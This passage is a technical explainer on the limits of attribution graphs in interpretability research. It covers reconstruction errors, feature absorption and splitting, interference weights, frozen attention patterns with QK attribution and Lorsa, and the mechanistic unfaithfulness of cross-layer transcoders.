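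Tracing one step further back gave worse results. The strongest causes of the parenthesis feature were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The strongest causes of the "question" feature followed the same pattern, and two of the three were the same features. Since a closing parenthesis and the word "question" have almost nothing in common, these edges explain very little. The experimenters concluded that ordinary SAEs are too local and that working circuits need features spanning several layers, as in a CLT. Five prompts on an old model can't settle that, but they do show that features with good labels can still have edges that don't make sense.

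### Tracing a mechanism that was already known

The company Goodfire tested CLTs on a task that researchers had already largely explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified MLP neurons that together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. If the CLT graph is accurate, its features should do something similar.

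They did so only in part. The graph correctly showed information flowing from the last part of "1711" to the final position, and several of the most influential features promoted large numbers. To see how each feature depends on the starting year, Goodfire ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different years. The top feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third, ranked 14th out of 137, wrongly promoted small numbers.

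Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general. Nothing in the earlier account corresponds to this feature. The neuron analysis may have missed it, or it may be an artifact of the CLT.

Some of the mismatch may come from how Goodfire chose its features. It took them from the graph of one prompt, whereas the earlier work averaged over many, and a feature that responds only to 11 is much more likely to appear in a graph for 1711. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, although features can correct one another when they act together. It didn't ablate any of them. A direct way to find out which features GPT-2's own computation depends on would be to ablate each one for many starting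 years and check whether the model then makes the errors that the feature's pattern predicts.

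## Causes that the trace leaves out

Researchers deliberately prune weak causes from the graph and can restore them by raising the pruning threshold. Other causes are missing even from the full graph. The dictionary may have failed to reconstruct the activity that mattered, or the relevant feature may be absent because another feature suppressed it. Features can also be too narrow to show what several prompts have in common, and a graph of one prompt leaves out links that matter only on other prompts.

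### Errors with no causes of their own

An attribution graph shows what an error node affects but not what caused it. The original MLP's neurons computed the activity that the error node represents, but the transcoder has no features that correspond to that computation, so the graph can't trace the activity further back.

The published case studies found interesting mechanisms despite their error nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which errors hid nearly all of the mechanism. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro to search for passwords, with some words scrambled and capitals in odd places. The model refused, and features for refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show which part of the request had led to the refusal, or whether the model had decoded the scrambled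 words.

A dictionary trained on ordinary text will probably do badly on text like this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a related problem, that dictionaries trained only on the kind of text used to pretrain the model had very few refusal features. Anyone who wants to trace refusals should therefore include conversations with refusals in the dictionary's training data. Tracing an unscrambled version of the request would probably give a more readable graph, but it would explain a different computation.

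Whether errors can be repaired depends partly on what they contain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the SAE's error from the original vector $x$:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Here $r$ is what the linear prediction misses. On new text, $B$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have explained none if the errors were pure noise. The squared length of the error was more predictable, usually with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

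The predictable part, $Bx$, shrank as the SAEs got wider, which suggests it contains features the smaller SAEs hadn't learned. In the middle layers, $r$ stayed about the same size across SAEs of very different widths with the same number of active features per token. If this trend continues, widening the SAEs alone won't eliminate $r$.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part to test whether $r$ differed in kind from $Bx$. The SAE trained on $r$ left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on $Bx$, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are modest, but they are consistent with $r$ being different in kind. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a researcher can't dismiss $r$ as harmless.

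Engels and colleagues tried two repairs. The first kept the dictionary but searched for the best set of active features for each vector, instead of letting the encoder choose them. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left $r$ almost unchanged. The second predicted the error from the outputs of SAEs at the components just before it. This is more useful for tracing because it gives the error some causes, but it accounted for at most about 10% of the total error.

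Errors can also carry information about a particular answer. One experiment tested this in Gemma 2 2B with prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb should be plural. Replacing the residual stream errors with those from a prompt whose subject was singular pushed the model towards the singular verb, so the errors must have contained information about the subject.

The experimenters then set the residual stream errors at the last token to their average values, except in the final two layers. Only 13% of the behaviour survived. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised this to roughly 80%. The errors seem to have mattered largely because those features depended on them, although removing so many errors may also have given the later layers input they couldn't handle. The features have readable labels, but a trace that continued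 one step further back would reach the errors.

All of this evidence comes from SAEs, and transcoder errors may behave differently. Larger dictionaries, cross-layer transcoders and skip connections reduce these errors but don't explain the error that remains.

### Features that were switched off

When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant feed into this group, so the "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

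When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. An ordinary graph would show how the model got from Michael Jordan to basketball, but not why it answered instead of apologising.

The omission occurs because the software includes only active features in the graph. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets 3 from the features for conversations and −5 from the known-answer features. Its preactivation is −2, so its activation is 0 and it has no effect on anything later. The graph therefore has no node for this feature, and it also lacks the −5 edge that kept the feature inactive.

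Researchers can find such features by running the model on two contrasting prompts and listing the features that are active on only one. They then add those features to the graph of the prompt on which they were inactive, and split each one's preactivation into contributions from its sources. In this case, the features to look for are active on the Batkin prompt but not on the Jordan prompt, and tracing back from them on the Jordan prompt shows what suppressed them.

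Interventions mostly confirmed the result. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in one case it chose chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not cause a refusal. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

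The same circuit helps explain a mistake the model makes without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. Strongly inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually caused the model to refuse. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features were active and the model replied that it didn't know. The model may have recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as knowing the answer.

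Contrasting prompts requires the researcher to guess which second prompt to use. Attribution graphs are appealing partly because they can reveal causes nobody suspected, and this advantage is lost if the researcher has to suspect the cause first. Checking every inactive feature instead isn't practical, because there are tens of millions of them.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which ablates the active features and checks which inactive ones switch on. In the example above, removing the known-answer features would raise the preactivation from −2 to 3, and the "can't answer" feature would appear. This search could still miss a feature that has two independent suppressors. If a second group also contributed −5, removing either group alone would raise the preactivation only from −7 to −2, and the feature would stay off.

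### Features at the wrong level

A feature can be active and have a sensible label but be too specific to give the explanation a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature should be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to be less general.

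The graph for any one of these prompts might contain a node that a researcher would reasonably label "say 'during'". Twelve such graphs would contain different nodes under the same label, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses one mechanism or several. Merging the features into a supernode makes each graph easier to read, but whoever merges them still has to judge whether they are one mechanism. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but reconstruct less of the model's activity.

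In *feature splitting*, a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Together the two features still cover the letter, and anyone who looks at both can see the split.

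*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The same paper describes a feature that seems to detect tokens starting with "S" and activates on most of them, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its decoder vector includes some of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

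Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature. Ablating the feature made the model much less likely to give "S" as the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction $w_1$ and "short" has the direction $w_2$, that the two are perpendicular and of length 1, and that "short" never occurs without "starts with S". An SAE can represent them in two ways:

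| | Features active on other S words | Features active on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $w_1$ | $w_1$ and $w_2$ |
| Absorption | $w_1$ | one feature for $w_1 + w_2$ |

Separate features for "starts with S" and "short" reconstruct every vector perfectly, and so does absorption, in which a single combined feature replaces both on "short". Absorption therefore uses one fewer active feature on that word. If 20% of tokens are other S words and 5% are "short", the average number of active features falls from 0.30 to 0.25 per token. An L1 penalty also favours absorption. With decoder vectors of length 1, the total activation on "short" is 2 for the separate features and $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) for the combined one.

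Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting, in which the general feature comes to mean "starts with S, but is not one of the words with its own feature". Longer training wouldn't fix this, because the solution with the gap has a lower loss.

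Absorption can make the graphs for two prompts differ even when the model handles both the same way. The graph for the first letter of most S words would go through the "starts with S" feature, but the graph for "short" would go directly from the word to the letter. A researcher comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the spelling of "short" and used a general rule for the others.

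Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it against a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a token's first letter from the model's activity. Among tokens the probe classifies correctly, the absorption rate is the share where the main features do not activate and a single other feature carries the letter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the highest average rates at about 35%.

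The survey also points out that ablating "short" establishes absorption for only one feature in one dictionary, and that the broader rates depend on the probe's directions being the right standard. However, the measure probably misses some cases, such as those where several features absorb the letter together. Although the measurements come from SAEs, transcoders should have the same problem, because the argument requires only a sparsity penalty and a general feature that is always present when a specific one is.

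A dictionary may also combine independent features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle". This again lowers the number of active features without making the reconstruction worse. In a graph, the combined feature would hide whether the color or the shape mattered.

The main proposed repair is a dictionary that keeps general and specific features side by side. A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and requires several groups of them to reconstruct the input on their own: the first $m_1$ features, the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction loss is

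$$\sum_i \|x-\hat{x}_{1:m_i}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ features. Suppose that the smallest group contains "starts with S" but not "short". If "starts with S" were silent on "short", this group would fail to reconstruct $w_1$ there and its squared error would rise by 1. The penalty for leaving a gap may now outweigh the saving in active features.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best or nearly best on tests such as finding and removing a particular concept, and that they continue to do well as the dictionary grows. But they may learn different features when retrained or when the sparsity changes. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for their Gemma 3 SAEs, but they still consider it an open problem whether this training helps with feature splitting.

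Other repairs have had mixed results. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages an SAE to use its features consistently across different inputs, and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compared several hierarchical designs on image models and found that almost all of them learned hierarchies with only two levels. An ordinary TopK SAE placed about a third of its features in a meaningful hierarchy, and one of the hierarchical designs did no better.

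Another option is to keep the dictionary unchanged and split its features afterwards. A *meta-SAE* is a second SAE trained on the decoder vectors of the first. One meta-SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Splitting the "short" feature this way might reveal the missing letter. Chanin and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they didn't test whether it solves absorption.

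### Links that matter on other prompts

Even a perfect graph of one prompt would leave out how the same features interact on other prompts. Transcoders seem to offer a way around this, because the part of a virtual weight that runs straight through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. In principle, a researcher could compute this fixed part, $V_{st}$, for every earlier feature $s$ and later feature $t$ to get a general map of the model.

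Most of the map would be *interference*, meaning links that exist only because the features share a limited space. In a residual stream with 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Among a million random directions, the one closest to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.1. Real features aren't random, but there are far too many for all of them to be perpendicular.

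Even a large interference link has no effect if the other inputs to $t$ keep $t$ below its threshold whenever $s$ is active, so size is a poor guide to which links matter. When researchers ablated individual virtual weights in a trained transformer and measured the change in its loss, they found helpful and harmful weights at every size.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general, and say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. A graph of one prompt excludes links between features that are never active together, because at least one of the two is always missing from the graph.

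The measure that Ameisen and colleagues use to filter out interference, *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA), is

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of $s$, counting each token in proportion to how active $t$ is there. A simpler version counts every token on which $t$ is active equally, but weak activations often have little to do with a feature's label, so it makes sense to give them less weight.

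Four invented sources for one target show what the measure does:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation of the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real cause | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Interference | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A frequent companion | 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 |
| A suppressor | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the interference, which had the largest positive weight. But it ranks the frequent companion above the real cause, although the companion's weight is only a fifth as large. The suppressor scores 0, the same as the interference, so a score of 0 can mean either that a link never matters or that it works every time.

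TWERA has still been useful for finding features that activate one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used it to explore how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises harmful requests. Links back from a general "harmful request" feature often led to features for particular kinds of harm, and links forward led to refusal features.

As a check, the researchers made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these also had strong TWERA links to one another. The agreement is encouraging because the graphs, unlike TWERA, don't use co-activation statistics. But both methods favour active features, so both could miss the same inhibition.

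Restricting the map to a narrow domain avoids some of these problems. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums. They could then use the raw virtual weights, and most of the links made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Raw weights keep their negative signs, so they preserve the inhibition that TWERA loses.

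The "can't answer" circuit has no such short list of inputs, and TWERA would mostly miss the inhibition that makes it work. Ablating links one at a time could reveal such inhibition, because a suppressed feature might switch on when the link from its suppressor is removed. But a dictionary with 30 million features has several hundred trillion pairs, so a researcher would first need another way to choose which pairs to test.

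## Attention patterns, which the trace takes as given

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves their causes out of an attribution graph, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues call the part of an attention head that determines where it looks the *query-key (QK) circuit*, and the part that determines what it copies the *output-value (OV) circuit*. Take a query position $i$, where the information arrives, and a key position $j$, where it might come from. The QK circuit computes a score from the residual stream vectors at both positions:

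$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. (The formula leaves out a constant that rescales every score.) The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the OV circuit copies information in proportion to them:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The attention score multiplies two residual stream vectors, and the softmax normalizes across key positions, so neither step is linear. Freezing the attention weights $A_{ij}$ leaves only the OV circuit, which is linear. But if a feature affects the output only by changing $A_{ij}$, the trace has no edge for that effect, however important it is.

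In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". They suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph doesn't show.

Researchers still accepted this limitation in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen froze the attention patterns of their language models, and *DifFRACT* did the same for image generators.

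### Two graphs without the deciding step

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples where frozen attention patterns make a graph nearly useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is *induction*, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it.

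The graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit. This edge correctly shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than another word. The graph leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

The second example is a multiple-choice prompt that asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the main edge in the graph goes from "B" features on the option's label to the "B" logit. A model that knew nothing about the war and always chose the second option could produce the same edge. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, uses multiple choice to explain why attention patterns matter, since all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to.

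### Splitting the score into pairs of features

The repair that Kamath and colleagues propose starts from the score, before the softmax. The score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the query vector if the key vector is fixed, and the other way round. They use an SAE to write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error, and then multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m\sum_n a_m\,a'_n\,(d_m^\top W_{QK}\,d_n) \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

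Here $a_m$ is the activation of feature $m$ at the query position, $a'_n$ is the activation of feature $n$ at the key position, and $d_m$ and $d_n$ are their decoder vectors. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms sum to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition *QK attribution*.

Suppose that the Aunt Sally prompt also mentioned a friend called Tom, and that one head's scores at the second "Aunt" had only two important terms (the numbers are invented):

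| Query feature and key feature | Score at "Sally" | Score at "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" and "name" | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle" | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If these were the only two positions, the softmax would give "Sally" 95% of the attention. Switching off either feature in the second pair removes the whole 3.0, and the head then splits its attention evenly between the two names. The 3.0 depends on both features together and can't be divided between them, so an ordinary edge, which has a single source, can't represent it.

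A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is hard to calculate in a transcoder graph, because an edge can span many layers. With 16 heads per layer, there are 17 routes through each layer (one through each head and one straight along the residual stream), so there are about two trillion paths through ten layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, its *head loading*, is

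$$a_s\,a_t\,(d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\,d_s)\,A^h$$

where $A^h$ is the attention that the head pays from the target's position to the source's.

The disadvantage is that effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only very close to the given prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders and adding a dictionary for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

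### What the pairs revealed

In the Aunt Sally example, QK attribution fills in two missing steps. First, at the original "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt". The main feature pairs match "first name" features on "Sally" with "title before a name" features on "Aunt". These heads copy information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, which then has a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Second, at the later "Aunt", other heads attend to tokens with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

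To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only as an input to the QK circuits of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence because the intervention changed only where the heads attended, not the information available for them to copy.

But they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They attribute this to later heads starting to attend to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

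For the multiple-choice question, the important key-side features mark an answer as correct. The heads attend to these features somewhat on any text, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

This explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but not how it came to mark 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace them further because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

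Much of a computation can take place in the attention pattern. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and compare that with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

In both versions, features on "banana" strongly activate the features that lead to the answer, so they don't explain why the answers differ. The versions differ in which attention heads carry the edges. The *concordance heads* attend to "banana" when the color fits, and the *discordance heads* attend to it when the color doesn't fit. Yellow and banana features together raise the attention score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads, while red and banana features do the opposite.

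Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also help check whether 18 + 5 = 23 by matching a feature for numbers that are 5 apart with the 5 in the prompt. Again, there was no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first.

QK attribution also helped explain an antonym prompt that earlier graphs had left unclear. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "grand" as the opposite of the French word "petit" (small). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show what reversed the meaning. The heads that carry these edges respond to "opposite" features on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited those features, the model predicted words like "faible" (weak) and "peu" (little) instead.

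Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used the method to explain attention that made no sense from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The top pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature. The researchers traced the Zambia feature back to an earlier head, which had copied it to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to connect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

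### Competition, repair and too many pairs

QK attribution explains a score, but what the head copies depends on the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at every other position. In the invented example, suppose Tom is an uncle, so the second pair also contributes 3.0 at "Tom". The score at "Sally" is still 4.0 and has the same explanation, but the attention to "Sally" falls from 95% to 50%.

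The "name" pair is misleading in a different way, because it contributes 1.0 at both positions and so doesn't affect which of the two names the head prefers. So it makes sense to look at how much more a pair contributes at the chosen position than at its rivals. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they still have to search by hand for the inhibition that matters.

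Because positions compete for a head's attention, an experiment can also make a cause look unimportant. If two positions hold the same information and a head attends to both, lowering the score of one mostly shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. *GIM* (2025) identifies this self-repair within the softmax as a reason to distrust standard tests of an explanation. Part of its remedy is a modified backward pass, which gave more faithful results than other gradient methods on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

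The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, so a complete list would have about 2 million terms per head, and doubling the length of the prompt would roughly quadruple that. With head loadings, a researcher needs to expand only the heads and positions that carried an important edge, but Kamath and colleagues still describe the method as "somewhat brute force".

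They also studied only ordinary attention layers. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the attention score depend on how far apart the tokens are, and the features don't contain this information. The method can be extended to such models, but the published induction example doesn't show how the model would choose between two aunts mentioned at different points.

Even a convincing pair may not describe the head's behaviour on other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs on individual examples suggested a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The head also joins the pieces of long words and connects one line break to the previous one.

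Luger and colleagues also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to help the model repeat content that the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct answer, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. These cases use different features, but the head's key weights map several of those features to similar directions. The researchers think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

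Researchers can work with directions they choose themselves instead of multiplying out all the pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) collect keys that match a query in one respect and keys that don't, while holding other properties fixed. They then find the directions in which the two sets interact differently with the query.

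Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of the five categories studied needed only one direction. Swapping two items' values along these directions moved some, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping along random directions moved much less.

Other heads handle questions such as which box the jam is in. Matching by the order the items appeared in took 2 or 3 dimensions, and matching by the item itself took 9 or 10. Changing both moved most of the attention, but part of the score remained unexplained. The method directly measures what is missing, but the researcher must know in advance what the head might be matching.

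### Replacing the attention layers

Transcoders solved a similar problem for MLP layers by replacing tangled neurons with sparse features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to do the same for attention by training a layer with many simple heads to imitate the original one. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't overcome the training difficulties.

Jermyn and colleagues then tried to rebuild the attention patterns from features that each match a single query direction with a single key direction. They struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspect that one query direction and one key direction per feature are too few, which fits the 9 or 10 dimensions that Lee and colleagues later found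 for matching items.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further by simplifying only the OV half. Their replacement layer, *Lorsa*, comes from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction to it:

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output} = z_i\,w_o$$

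The number $z_i$ works like a feature's activation, and only the heads with the largest values stay active at each token. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32, with 128 active per token. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original layer.

Some of the results are easy to interpret. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three. He and colleagues also compared automated interpretability scores for Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons, did worse in 3 and tied in 15.

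But Lorsa doesn't simplify the QK half. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of query and key dimensions, so they kept as many as in the original heads and had groups of Lorsa heads share each QK circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group has 128 heads. A Lorsa head therefore shows what information moves, but explaining why it moves still requires splitting an attention score into many pairs.

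Most of Lorsa's heads were inactive, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports far fewer dead parameters and better reconstruction when training starts from the original heads' directions and QK weights. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so the two methods may miss some of the same activity. In a later conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report Lorsa heads that perform induction on characters instead of whole tokens. They also replaced all the layers of a toy transformer with sparse parts and obtained clean circuits that hold across prompts.

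Luger and colleagues object that heads with one output direction split up behaviours that belong together. An induction head in the original model can copy almost any word, whereas Lorsa has separate heads for copying "you", "ve" and last names. The model may use a single mechanism for all of these, and a graph made with Lorsa would then show that mechanism as different nodes on different prompts.

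Researchers also disagree about whether attention heads are the right units. Jermyn and colleagues trained *multitoken transcoders*, whose features move between positions using mixtures of the original attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same error. They took this as evidence of *attention superposition*, in which one unit of attention is spread over several heads, and He and colleagues found that about 25% of their Lorsa heads were spread in this way.

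Luger and colleagues, writing later, say they have no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Lorsa's head for copying "you" doesn't qualify, because the two original heads it corresponds to almost equally are both recognisable induction heads on their own. Redundancy between heads could therefore explain some of the spreading across heads.

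Since April 2026, anyone has been able to use Neuronpedia to generate graphs that combine transcoders with Lorsa. Lin and colleagues announced the site's support for OpenMOSS's *complete replacement models*, which replace both the MLP and attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Lorsa heads appear as nodes, and selecting one shows the individual features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention scores. A user can therefore look for the match on "Aunt" or the mark on the correct answer without building the analysis from scratch.

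The announcement included no replacement or completeness scores, so it doesn't show how much of the model's computation these graphs capture. This matters because Kamath and colleagues abandoned two similar combinations when errors dominated the graph, and Lorsa also has errors. Before interpreting one of these graphs, a user should check how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The listed pairs also need testing in the original model, with the attention patterns allowed to change, because a list of what raised one position's score leaves out the other positions competing for attention.

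## Traces that fit the output but misdescribe the computation

A graph can describe the wrong computation even without the noticeable gaps that error nodes and frozen attention patterns leave. Traces through transcoders explain the replacement model, and training only pushes that model to produce the same numbers as the original. Different procedures can produce the same numbers, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a dictionary with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the network's, and would then make large errors on other kinds of text. They use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean how closely a replacement model's responses to changes match the original's.

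Olah (2025) says in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the problem arose with the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a layer's activity contains. If its features are interpretable and reconstruct the activity, the description won't be misleading about the contents, though it may be awkward for studying computation. A transcoder describes how a layer computes its output from its input, and it can match the output using a different computation from the layer's.

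Using one transcoder per layer limits how far the two procedures can diverge, because each transcoder has to match the network's true activity after a single nonlinearity. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allows more divergence, because its early features can write a later layer's output directly, without using anything the layers in between computed.

### A two-step computation traced as one step

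Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed what can happen with this freedom. They built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network has no attention, only two MLP layers that add their outputs to a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

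$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

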